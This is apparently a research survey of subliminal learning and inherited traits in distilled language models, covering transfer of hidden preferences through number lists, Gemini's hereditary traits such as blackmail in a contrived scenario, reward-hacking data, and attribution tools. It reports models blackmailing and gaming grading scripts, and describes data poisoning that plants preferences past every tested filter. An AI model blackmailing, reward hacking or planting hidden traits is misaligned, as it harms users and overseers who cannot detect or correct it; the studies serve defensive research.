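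This account also predicts which traits will transfer. For four of the sixteen animals tested in Qwen2.5-7B (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), adding the vector never made the model name the animal, and students didn't acquire a preference for it either.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, only partly agree. In their experiments, students of steered teachers learned the steering vector, but students of prompted teachers didn't, even though they acquired the preference at least as strongly. The two studies used different models and computed their vectors differently. Blank and colleagues compared system prompts, while Hadley and Gultepe used requests to talk about each animal. A prompt to love cats and a request to discuss them may push a model in different directions, so the results may not contradict each other.

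Hadley and Gultepe also added random noise to the weights of a model before using it as both teacher and student. If meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives, carried the trait, the noise should have weakened the transfer. Instead, the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This suggests that accidental connections within the model carry the trait.

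### An artefact of LoRA or something more general

Most of these experiments fine-tuned the student with LoRA. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the rank of the LoRA correction, which controls how many directions of change it allows. Transfer was weak at very low ranks, peaked at intermediate ones and weakened again at high ones. The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. They suggest that a student with more freedom can fit the numbers directly, while a more restricted one fits them through a change that also affects its responses about animals.

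They also found that the effect depended strongly on the system prompt. The table shows how often a Qwen student, trained at rank 32 on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, gave wolves as its answer.

| System prompt during training | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with the ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
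| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The preference appears mainly when the training and test prompts match. A developer who tested the last student only with the Qwen prompt would conclude that it had become unusually uninterested in wolves. Zhao and colleagues also found habits that depended on the training prompt in their goblin experiments, although those habits were visible in every example.

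Some of the effect may also come from how the answers were counted. Nief and colleagues searched the answers for the animal's name, and students with a wolf preference often answered "wolverine", which contains it.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against the LoRA explanation. Tang and colleagues produced transfer in Pythia-160M, a small open model, while training all its weights. Blank and colleagues had concluded that subliminal learning needs an adaptive optimiser, which sets a separate step size for each weight, but Tang and colleagues produced it with plain gradient descent once they raised the learning rate.

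So the effect doesn't require LoRA, at least in this small model. But it does depend on rank and prompt, so failing to find it under one group of settings is weak evidence against it.

### Replications that disagree

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment and added actors, politicians and chess moves. The effect was strong in Qwen2.5-7B, weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. Politicians transferred more strongly than animals. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, Qwen named him about 78% of the time, compared with 0.06% for the control student.

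Some preferences shifted in the opposite direction, with Qwen becoming less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favored them. Chess moves generally carried traits less well than numbers. The researchers expected single digits to carry less information than three-digit numbers, but transfer got stronger as the numbers got shorter.

They suggest that finding out what makes Ministral different could help prevent the problem. But they used LoRA at rank 8 throughout, and Nief and colleagues found that some traits barely transfer at that rank. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe searched for suitable training settings and got students that named the target animal almost every time. So Ministral might also be susceptible under settings that nobody has tried.

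### Students that learn a neighbouring trait

A test for the teacher's exact trait can miss what the student learned. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained students on data from teachers with 30 different favourite colours, cities or animals, then measured the change in every possible answer. For teacher trait z and student answer z′, they averaged

log [ p_after(z′) / p_before(z′) ]

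over ten questions. A teacher that loved emerald, for example, could raise "green" more than "emerald".

The teacher's own trait gained the most in 24.7% of cases, compared with the 3.3% expected by chance among 30 possible answers. In the other 75.3%, some other answer gained more. The gains also tended to cluster among similar traits.

That clustering is hard to reconcile with a purely accidental mechanism. Hadley and Gultepe argue that similar prompts, such as ones about lions and tigers, needn't produce similar numbers. But Zhao and Zhong found that traits which shifted the number probabilities in similar ways also tended to transfer to each other. Perhaps the links between animals and numbers are accidental, but similar animals share some of them because the model represents those animals similarly.

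### Transfer between different models

If subliminal learning required identical starting weights, developers could prevent it by generating their data with an unrelated model. Tang and colleagues tested whether it does, using groups of models that share some parts of their history but not others. They counted how many students ended up with a stronger preference than every control student.

| What teacher and student had in common | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
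|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Chance doesn't explain the last row. The researchers found 774 such students between the two architectures, whereas random relabelling would produce more than 229 only 5% of the time. But the effect is far smaller than within one model, and the table overstates its typical size because the last column leaves out every student that failed to beat the controls. Using a different generator therefore greatly reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

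Part of the signal may simply be how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same overall frequencies, which removed any dependence on the prompt or on earlier numbers. This data still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Developers can measure and adjust these frequencies. In larger models, though, the signal seems to depend more on context. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises work by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced much of the signal to the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Ignoring those positions during training removed most of the transfer.

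Filtering text is even less useful when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. In another experiment by Tang and colleagues, the student wrote all the training text itself, and the teacher supplied only probabilities for each next token. The researchers removed text that mentioned the animal, but the preference still transferred. The teacher was giving some probability to animal words that never appeared in the text. Excluding those words from the calculation greatly reduced the transfer but didn't stop it.

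### Separating the prompt from the model

Azarbal and colleagues tested whether their result was subliminal by training other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. These models also hacked more when the prompt was removed than when it was kept, so they concluded that the cause was more general than a model-specific signal. The visible reasoning about tests is the obvious candidate. The test would have been stronger with a model from another company, since Cloud and colleagues found that some OpenAI models can influence each other subliminally.

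A fuller version would have two models write solutions to the same problems, each under a neutral prompt and under one that encourages hacking. The developer would filter all four datasets identically and train a copy of the first model on each. Suppose the copies trained on the first model's data hack 12% of the time when the prompt encouraged hacking and 4% when it was neutral, while for the second model's data the rates are 9% and 4%. The prompt then adds 8 points when teacher and student are the same model and 5 when they aren't. The 3-point difference could be a subliminal effect, or the two models might have reasoned differently under the same instructions. Having a third model rewrite all the reasoning in its own words would help distinguish these explanations.

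## Inherited traits in production pipelines and over repeated distillation

In most experiments on inherited traits, researchers deliberately introduce a trait into a model. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team instead looked for the source of unwanted traits that Gemini, a commercial model, already had. Other researchers have tracked deliberately introduced traits through ten or more rounds of training, long after the data that first produced them was no longer in the training set.

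### What fine-tuning alone reproduces

For *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind took copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had finished only pretraining and fine-tuned them on Gemini's usual SFT data. The paper reports that these copies scored much like the released models, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The tests included ethical dilemmas, refusals of harmless requests and cheating on a programming task.

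The later stages made little difference to what these tests measure, but SFT didn't necessarily create the traits. The team credits pretraining and SFT jointly, and one reader asked how much of the result came from pretraining alone. Another reader suggested that Google's safety RL may just be weak, in which case the result provides little evidence about RL elsewhere. The team limits its claim to current Gemini models.

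SFT data can also carry the effects of earlier reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's recycled goblin examples may have done. A comparison like this one would then make SFT look like the source of a trait that began with a reward.

### Comparing Gemini's pipeline with Olmo's

A second post, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, examines three "hereditary traits" that Gemini 3 Flash shows after SFT:

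- Negative emotion, scored from 0 to 10, when a user keeps telling the model it is wrong.
- Date confusion, meaning doubt that the year is really 2026, when the model summarises documents from that year.
- Blackmail, in a contrived scenario where the model comes across compromising information.

The team had tried removing the examples that showed a trait, but this worked surprisingly badly. To find out why, they compared Gemini's pipeline with that of Olmo 3, an open model that doesn't show these traits after SFT. The two pipelines differ in the pretrained model, the SFT prompts and the answers. The team kept Gemini 3 Flash as the pretrained model, used 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's data, and varied only the source of the answers.

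Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but largely disappeared with the answers in Olmo's own dataset, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Both runs used the same model and prompts, so the answers must explain the difference. With two other teachers, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, the student's scores also tended to follow the teacher's. But students weren't simply copying their teachers, since they showed less date confusion and more blackmail than their teachers did.

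Olmo almost never noticed the opportunity for blackmail, so it is a poor comparison for this behavior. The version of Gemini 3 Flash trained on Olmo's answers noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other versions did, and was the least likely to act on it.

Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched to Olmo's prompts, and it hardly mattered which model answered them. Perhaps Olmo's prompts rarely involve repeated criticism, so the model falls back on tendencies from pretraining. Or perhaps Gemini's own prompts draw out frustrated answers in a way that Olmo's never do. Pretraining probably contributes too, since Olmo's base model scored much lower than Gemini's after training on Olmo data.

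### Swapping the answers and dropping the prompts

The team then tried to narrow down which answers mattered. They picked the 734 prompts where either Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date for date confusion, and the 540 prompts where either answer involved role-play for blackmail. They trained four versions of the model for each trait.

| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Trait after training |
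|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Yes |
| Dropped | Olmo's answers | No |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | No |
| Dropped | Gemini's answers | Yes |

Swapping keeps all the prompts and the size of the dataset, and changes only who answered some of them. Dropping leaves the remaining examples untouched, but the dataset shrinks and no longer shows the model how to answer that kind of prompt. A swap amounts to two changes:

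effect of swapping = effect of removing Gemini's answers + effect of adding Olmo's answers.

Dropping the prompts makes only the first change. It had almost no effect, so nearly all the benefit of swapping came from the second.

The team describes the selected prompts as both sufficient and necessary for the traits. The first row of the table supports "sufficient", but the last row shows that Gemini's answers to those prompts weren't necessary. The rest of Gemini's answers could produce the trait without them, so the data contained more than one sufficient cause. A developer who tried only the swap would conclude that the date answers caused date confusion, but would conclude the opposite after trying only deletion.

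Blackmail was easier to induce than date confusion. Training on almost every group of Gemini answers that the team tried made the student blackmail more often, even when the group contained answers to just 89 prompts where one of the models had refused. The team guesses that Gemini blackmails because it tends to role-play, and that a student learns this broader tendency.

The team began with seven hypotheses about why filters fail. The experiments weakened some of them.

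| Why a trait might survive filtering | What the experiments suggest |
|---|---|
| Mild examples slip past the filter | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning | Less likely, because teacher and student had different starting weights |
| SFT teaches the model that it is Gemini, and it then acts as its pretraining data suggests Gemini would | Unlikely in a simple form, because the three traits behaved differently |
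| The remaining answers imply a character who would have the trait | Still possible, with mild support |
| The SFT prompts don't cover the situation, so the model falls back on pretraining | Possible for negative emotion |
| Certain prompts produce the trait whoever answers them | Possible for negative emotion, but not the main cause of the other two |
| Pretraining fixes the trait whatever SFT data follows | Wrong for date confusion and blackmail, since other teachers' answers largely removed them |

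The evidence against subliminal learning isn't conclusive, because two Gemini models might be "behaviourally matched" in the sense used in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

### An open replication

Conmy (2026), in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, repeated parts of this work with public models. In each experiment, a teacher answered 20,000 prompts of the kind used for Olmo, and Conmy used LoRA to fine-tune a student from a different model family on the answers. The negative-emotion experiment cost about $33 before filtering.

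For blackmail, the teacher was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmails almost every time in the version of the scenario Conmy used. The student was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which had already had chat training.

| Training data for Nemotron | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| Gemma's answers without the 844 role-play prompts | 26.2% |
| Gemma's answers, with Qwen3.5-9B answering the role-play prompts | 8.7% |

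Deleting the prompts changed the rate by less than half a point, while adding Qwen's answers lowered it by 17.5 points. These results closely match the Gemini result. However, blackmail did not transfer to Qwen3.5-9B-Base, so a teacher's trait doesn't transfer to every student.

Negative emotion depended on the teacher here, unlike in Google DeepMind's experiment. A Qwen student of Gemma 3 27B, an unusually gloomy model, expressed more of it than a student of Llama 3.1 70B. After one filter removed 1,011 gloomy examples, the Gemma student's average negative emotion score was 0.68 out of 10. Combining several filters removed 1,988 examples but only lowered the score to 0.63. Conmy also removed every answer that mentioned Google or its models. The student stopped identifying itself as Gemma but stayed just as gloomy, so the gloom can't have come from imitating Gemma as a character.

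Conmy also tested a trait from another study, the denial of facts that the Chinese government censors. Llama 3.2 3B denied about 1% of such facts before training and about 35% after training on answers from Qwen3.5-9B, even with China-related material filtered out. The filter removed only 4 of the 20,000 examples. Conmy then added 660 questions about China. Llama denied 48% of the facts when Qwen had answered these questions and about 5% when Gemma had. A small number of examples on the relevant topic therefore outweighed the effect of the other 20,000.

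Conmy couldn't replicate date confusion. None of the teachers showed it, but neither did Gemini 3 Flash, so the test may have been too weak to detect it.

### Traits that were there before fine-tuning

A trait first seen after SFT may already have been in the model. Rosser and Lee, in *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*, fine-tuned a version of Olmo 3 7B on a 1% sample of its SFT data. They used several methods to find the examples most responsible for seven behaviours, then removed the top 10% and retrained. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random. The model still told users that their feelings were valid, although fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained a similar statement.

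Removing selected training examples can prevent misalignment. Rosser and Lee trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless chats, and it gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that a language-model judge picked out reduced this to zero, while removing 6,000 at random reduced it only to 13.9%.

The seven behaviours, by contrast, didn't seem to need their own examples. Most of them appeared even when the model trained only on programming problems. Before SFT, Olmo had already gone through a stage of training that included chat and reasoning data. Rosser and Lee think the model learned to imitate assistants during that stage, and that SFT mostly made it do so more consistently. Someone who compared the model before and after SFT would wrongly conclude that SFT had taught it such behaviours.

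Refusing harmful requests was the exception. Filtering the SFT examples reduced refusals, training on programming problems alone didn't produce them, and adding the kind of example that had been filtered out to the programming data brought them back. The SFT examples are therefore a reasonable explanation for the refusals.

### An owl preference over ten generations

Cloud and colleagues showed that a preference for owls can pass from a teacher to a student through lists of numbers. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, repeated that step ten times. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 answers about owls and had it continue 30,000 number sequences. They kept only the outputs made of digits and punctuation, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. Each copy then wrote the numbers used to train the next.

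At each generation, Vo and colleagues asked the model to choose animals and counted mentions of owls. They also measured its internal activations with a probe. For each lineage, they found the direction in which owl training had shifted the activations of the other two lineages' teachers, then measured how far the student's activations had moved in that direction.

| Generation | Mentions owls, default system prompt | Mentions owls, no system prompt | Probe, as a share of the teacher's reading (default prompt) |
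|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| 1 | 55.6% | 1% | 75% |
| 10 | 21.1% | 0% | 57% |

The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. Most of the drop in the owl rate came in the first step, the only one where the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. After that, the rate fell on average by about 10% of its previous value each generation. Ten generations are too few to show whether it would reach zero or level off.

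Without the default system prompt, the preference was almost invisible, probably because every student had trained with that prompt. This was already true in the first generation, so repeated distillation wasn't the cause. Yet even at generation ten, the probe gave a positive reading on all 20 test questions without the prompt.

However, a positive probe reading is weak evidence of a preference for owls. With the default prompt, the probe was also positive in a lineage that never passed on the preference, and a decoy direction built from two sets of prompts about dolphins gave positive readings too. Steering provides stronger evidence. When the researchers added a generation-ten student's shift in activations to the original model, with no system prompt, the model mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers. Shifts from two control lineages produced no mentions. This shows that the student's shift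 contains something about owls. But the added shift was nearly as large as the activations themselves, so the result doesn't show that the student, which didn't mention owls itself, was close to doing so.

One control lineage repeated the procedure for two generations without the owl training. The other began with a teacher that favored owls but mostly wrote words when asked for numbers, so the filter kept only 444 of its 30,000 outputs. When the researchers also cut a successful teacher's data to 444 examples, the first student's owl rate fell from 36.7% to 3.9%, close to the original model's 2.5% on the same questions.

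Vo and colleagues chose the first of the three main lineages in advance, but picked the other two because the filter kept most of their teachers' outputs. The figures for these three chains may therefore not generalise, and a randomly chosen teacher might pass on much less.

The lineage also shows why a trait may not be attributable to a single stage. Without its own fine-tuning, the generation-ten model would be the original model, which doesn't mention owls. But there would also have been no preference to pass on if the owl training ten generations earlier hadn't happened. Removing either stage would therefore remove the whole 21.1%, yet a developer who examined the last stage's data would find only numbers.

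### When traits hold steady or grow

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied traits that are visible in the training text, such as superstitious optimism, sycophancy and contempt for people. When each round finetuned the initial model on the previous model's answers or documents, the traits mostly faded or held steady. With enough data, one trait persisted for 20 rounds without growing stronger. In this kind of loop, each new round mostly restores what the previous model already had.

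A trait counted as growing if, in round four or later, its score was at least 15 points out of 100 above the first trained model's. Only 12 of 270 runs on documents met this standard. When four cases of growth from the experiments on answers were repeated with new random seeds, the growth usually disappeared, and it never returned when the first model was also retrained. This is what one would expect after selecting the most extreme of many noisy runs. Growth also tended to ruin the text, and one model ended up writing little except lucky emojis.

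Preference training was different. Each round of DPO taught the model to prefer the latest model's answers to the initial model's. Traits grew across a wide range of settings when each round continued from the latest model, but mostly didn't when each round restarted from the initial model.

The same calculation that explains why unfiltered outputs teach nothing on average also helps explain this contrast. At the start of a round, DPO's average push on the model π is proportional to

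E[∇log π(preferred answer)] − E[∇log π(rejected answer)].

If training continues from the latest model, the preferred answers are the model's own, so the first term averages to zero. The second term pushes the model away from the initial model's answers, and existing differences between the two tend to grow. If training restarts from the initial model, the rejected answers are the model's own, so the second term is zero. The first term then pushes the model towards the latest model's answers, which is ordinary imitation.

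The training signal only favored newer answers over older ones. It did not reward optimism in particular, but optimism grew because it distinguished the newer answers from the older ones. The latest round caused the latest increase, but an earlier stage determined which trait would increase.

A bias can also grow without any preference data. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on human-written biographies, then for five rounds on its own. They used an index of how much the model's accuracy at identifying a person's occupation differed between men and women. When the model generated biographies by completing the openings of real ones, the index rose from 13.2 to 19.4. When it wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the index rose to 18.8 by the second round but fell back to 13.5 by the fifth.

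Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias rises before a model visibly deteriorates. The first round supports this, since bias rose in both versions while scores on the MMLU test barely moved. But by the fifth round, MMLU scores had fallen from 42% to 32% in one version and to 25%, the level of guessing, in the other, so the later figures mix growing bias with general damage. Training on the human biographies had also raised the bias index, from 10.3 to 13.2, so bias can rise without synthetic text.

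They report that bias also grew when the weights didn't carry over between rounds. Restarting from a fixed model therefore doesn't always stop bias from growing, though it mostly did for Roe and colleagues.

### When models learn from one another

A trait can also come from a model outside the developer's lineage. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) gave two copies of a small Llama model some shared public text and a private dataset each, one of science questions and the other of mathematics problems. For 15 rounds, both models trained on a mixture of their original data and text the two models had written. The table shows the science model's results, where a lower loss is better.

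| Model-written share of the data | Loss on science | Loss on mathematics | Similarity of the two models' science answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 → 2.9 | 2.0 → 2.5 | 0.73 → 0.70 |
| Half | 2.8 → 2.9 | 2.0 → 1.4 | 0.73 → 0.88 |
| All | 2.8 → 3.0 | 2.0 → 1.8 | 0.73 → 0.86 |

With an equal mixture, the science model got much better at predicting mathematics answers without training on the other model's private dataset. The run with no model-written text rules out extra training as the reason. The models wrote their text in response to prompts from their private datasets, so the science model may have learned from the questions as well as the answers. The two models also became more alike.

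Vu and colleagues derive the same pattern for linear models, where each model's estimate gradually comes to depend on everyone's private data. For example, suppose companies A and B each have a model that exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training data. A habit appears in none of A's original data and all of B's, and each company trains on half original data and half text drawn equally from both models. The habit settles at 25% of A's outputs and 75% of B's. A could not find the cause by searching its own original data. If B then removed the habit from its original data, A's rate would gradually fall to zero without any change by A.

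## Experiments and tools for tracing a behaviour to its cause

If a trait could have come from either the model that wrote the data or the reward, the most reliable way to find out which is to train models with every combination of data-writing model and reward. Tools that work with an existing model take less compute, but researchers can only use them to answer narrower questions.

### Varying the generator and the reward separately

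Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on another model's answers, trains it further with reinforcement learning, and finds that the resulting model games tests in 35% of its answers. The developer then repeats the process using answers from a model that doesn't game tests, and using random rewards as a control, keeping the prompts, the number of examples and the settings the same. This is called a *factorial* experiment. The results below are invented.

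| Generator | Random reward | Real reward | Effect of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5% | 8% | 3 points |
| Trait-bearing | 20% | 35% | 15 points |

The reward adds 3 points with the clean generator and 15 with the trait-bearing one. The difference between these effects, 12 points, is the *interaction*.

Suppose the base model gamed tests 5% of the time and the trained model did so 35% of the time. Of the 30-point rise, 15 points come from the generator alone, 3 from the reward alone, and 12 appear only when both are present. Dropping the reward from the original pipeline would therefore remove 15 points, and replacing the generator would remove 27. A plain before-and-after comparison would show only the total rise, so a developer who had just introduced the reward might blame it for all 30 points.

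The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. The reward multiplies the rate by 1.6 with the clean generator and by 1.75 with the other, so its relative effect is nearly the same with both. This fits the covariance formula, in which a filter raises the rate of a rare feature roughly in proportion to how common the feature already is.

The main drawback is the number of runs needed. If runs with identical settings vary with a standard deviation of 6 points, three runs per combination give the interaction a standard error of about 7 points, so an interaction of 12 points could easily be chance. Nine runs per combination reduce the standard error to 4 points but require 36 runs in total. Even then, the 3-point effect of the reward with the clean generator would be hard to distinguish from zero.

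This is affordable with small models. Conmy's replication of inherited negative emotion cost about $33, so 36 similar runs would cost about $1,200, or more with reinforcement learning. For a frontier model, a developer might manage a few short runs from a late checkpoint, but these can test only the stages after it.

### When small models can stand in for large ones

Small experiments can understate or overstate an effect. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that planting a liking for a person, religion or country through harmless-looking answers works better on larger models, so a small model would understate the risk. But small experiments also tend to use LoRA, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that LoRA students took up these preferences more strongly than fully fine-tuned ones at every rank tested. Using LoRA may therefore overstate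 the risk, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

A small model is therefore better for finding out whether a cause can produce a trait, or which of two causes matters more, than for predicting how often the trait will occur. The answer is more trustworthy if it holds at two or three model sizes and under the training method that the large model will use. Some traits also require abilities that a small model may lack. For example, a model that never recognizes an opportunity for blackmail can't be used to study what would lead it to take one.

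### Estimating the effect of one example

When retraining is too expensive, a developer can choose from several tools.

| Tool | What it needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data attribution | A model, its training data and examples of the behaviour | A score for each training example |
| GradDiff | A model, suspect answers and clean answers to the same prompts | Labels for what distinguishes the suspect answers |
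| Model diffing | The model before and after training | A description of what changed inside it |
| Provenance records | Logs made when the data was written | The history of each example |
| Watermark test | A secret key and access to the trained model | Evidence that the model trained on marked text |
| Synthetic-text detector | A body of text and a sample of older human writing | A contamination score |

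The best-known form of training-data attribution is the *influence function*, which estimates what would happen if the developer removed one example and retrained. Suppose training has found the weights with the lowest average loss L over n examples, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of that average. Removing example z moves the best weights by about

δ = (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

which changes the loss on a test output z′ by ∇L(z′)ᵀδ. Multiplying by n gives the influence score:

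I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

If the score is positive, removing z would make z′ less likely, so training on z helped to produce z′. A simple example is a model that learns only the average of ten numbers, using half the squared error as its loss. If the average is 5 and one of the numbers is 14, the formula predicts that removing the 14 will lower the average by 0.9, while the actual drop is 1.

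The formula fits language models less well, because their training rarely reaches a true minimum and H is too large to invert. Practical methods approximate H or ignore it. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three of these methods on GPT-2-style models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the data and another without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. Comparing the two models confirmed which test cases depended on the removed sentences. They then checked whether each method ranked those sentences highly.

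The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but some didn't contain the construction or fact being traced. Some of those may still be real causes, since a model can learn grammar from related sentences, but a developer can't assume that the top of the list contains the construction or fact. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite earlier work in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the top 500 only 30% to 55% of the time.

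Attribution can now cover a full fine-tuning dataset. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) leave out the Hessian (H), compute gradients only for the last four blocks of the network, and compare each example's compressed gradient with those of unwanted outputs. With this method, they processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors.

One test of the method used models that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Given an insecure example and a closely matched secure one, the method scored the insecure one higher 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model (chance is 50% for both). In another test, removing the highest-scoring 20% of a public dataset before training cut the success rate of an automated jailbreak attack by up to 22%, and worked better than filtering with a language-model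 judge. This shows that the removed examples mattered as a group, but many of them may have been harmless.

Someone who downloads a model may have neither its training history nor the means to repeat the training. For this case, *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging attribution scores by training the finished model further and averaging the results. This measures how sensitive the finished model is to an example, which may differ from the example's effect early in training. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) reports that scores from a substitute model can be informative even if the substitute was never trained on the dataset.

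Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that standard attribution also ignores chance in training. A score for one trained model may therefore be due to chance in that run.

### Attribution in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the training examples are rollouts, and the reward decides which way each one pushes the model. Let A be the advantage of rollout y, b an output that shows the behaviour, and η the step size. A small update on y changes log π(b) by about

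η · A · (∇log π(y) · ∇log π(b)).

Suppose two rollouts mention goblins, and the gradient of each has a dot product of 0.2 with the gradient of some other goblin text. The first rollout has an advantage of 1 and the second has an advantage of −0.5. The first therefore raises the log-probability of that text by 0.2η and the second lowers it by 0.1η, a difference that a search for the word would miss. If the advantage comes from a combined reward, the developer can split it into its parts, as with the covariance, and see which part caused the change.

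This calculation needs the weights at the time of the update, so the developer has to save checkpoints during training. It also measures only the direct effect, which in a self-training loop can be smaller than the indirect effect through later rollouts.

### Signals spread thinly over a dataset

Scoring examples one at a time can fail even when the data clearly carries a trait. Suppose each of 40,000 answers pushes a student towards the trait by 0.02 standard deviations of the noise in the scores. A trait-bearing answer then outscores a clean one only 50.6% of the time, so individual scores are useless for filtering. But averaging all 40,000 scores divides the noise by 200, which puts the average push four standard errors above zero.

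In other cases the signal is concentrated in particular tokens. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) scored number lists from teachers that favoured particular animals, then trained new students on the highest- and lowest-ranked parts. When they ranked tokens with EK-FAC, one of the more careful approximations of the influence function, the top 10% gave a Qwen student as strong a preference for dogs as the full dataset. The difference between high- and low-ranked tokens was smaller for elephants. Scoring whole lists was less reliable, and with Olmo it hardly worked except for dogs. Ranking by plain gradient similarity had no significant effect in more than a third of the settings.

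Scoring whole lists makes it hard to isolate the tokens that carry the signal. If 10% of tokens carry it and each list has 30 tokens, the average list contains three of them. Even if the lists were ranked perfectly, the top tenth would contain only about a fifth of these tokens, because nearly every list has some.

Removing training examples one at a time can fail to reveal a cause when the examples are redundant. If any 100 of 1,000 examples are enough to produce a trait, removing one changes nothing, so no example has an effect on its own even though together they are the whole cause. Google DeepMind gives this as a reason for swapping the teacher on large groups of prompts. MIT research described in WebWire's *When AI art has no author* found the same effect in image generators. Models trained on large datasets often produced the same images after the researchers removed any single training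 image.

An example's effect can also depend on the rest of the data. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of reward hacking, each with a prompt telling the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. Under that prompt, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, close to the rate before fine-tuning. When these examples made up 20% of the data and the rest were clean examples with an ordinary prompt, the rate rose to 16%.

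The proposed explanation resembles the problem with preference data in which two features always occur together. In the hacking examples, the task always appears with the special prompt, and training mostly ties the trait to the task. Adding clean examples of the task without the prompt rules that out, so training ties the trait to the prompt instead. Anyone who tested the hacking examples on their own would have judged them nearly harmless. Diluting the data with clean examples doesn't always have this effect, and in Phantom Transfer it weakens the trait.

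Summing scores over groups of documents can recover a weak signal. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Riedl (2026) found the scores of individual documents too noisy to show which parts of Olmo 3 7B's pretraining data supported social reasoning, so he summed them over 576 combinations of topic and format. Literature scored highly. Making the model unlearn the high-scoring topics lowered its performance on the matching benchmark more than the random controls did, which is some evidence that the scores reflect real causes.

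### GradDiff and the Phantom Transfer datasets

The Phantom Transfer datasets are useful for testing such tools because the cause of the behaviour is known. Draganov and colleagues used a system prompt to instruct Gemma 3 12B or GPT-4.1 to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and had it give short answers to 52,000 everyday prompts. They also made a clean version without the system prompt. They discarded every answer from the poisoned version that matched one of about 100 patterns or in which a judge, told how the attack worked, found any trace of the target.

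Students still acquired the preferences. In one set of runs, Qwen3-14B trained on Gemma's answers named Ronald Reagan as its favourite 96% of the time and Catholicism 12% of the time, whereas students trained on clean answers never named either. None of the eleven defences reliably stopped the transfer, including one in which another model rewrote every answer. A classifier trained on labelled examples identified which of five datasets an answer came from only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

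*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) used these datasets to test GradDiff, which searches for the trait without a description of it. GradDiff compares the gradients produced by poisoned and clean answers, and describes the difference with labelled features of the model's internal activity. Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written news article, lists the labels for the four targets as British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history. A similar method based on activations gave less relevant labels.

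Hadley and Gultepe found a similar contrast in number lists, where gradients contained a signal of the teacher's favourite animal but activations didn't. They thought they probably couldn't have identified the animal without already knowing its direction inside the model. Phantom Transfer may be an easier case because ordinary prose can contain faint hints that people can name, such as British spelling.

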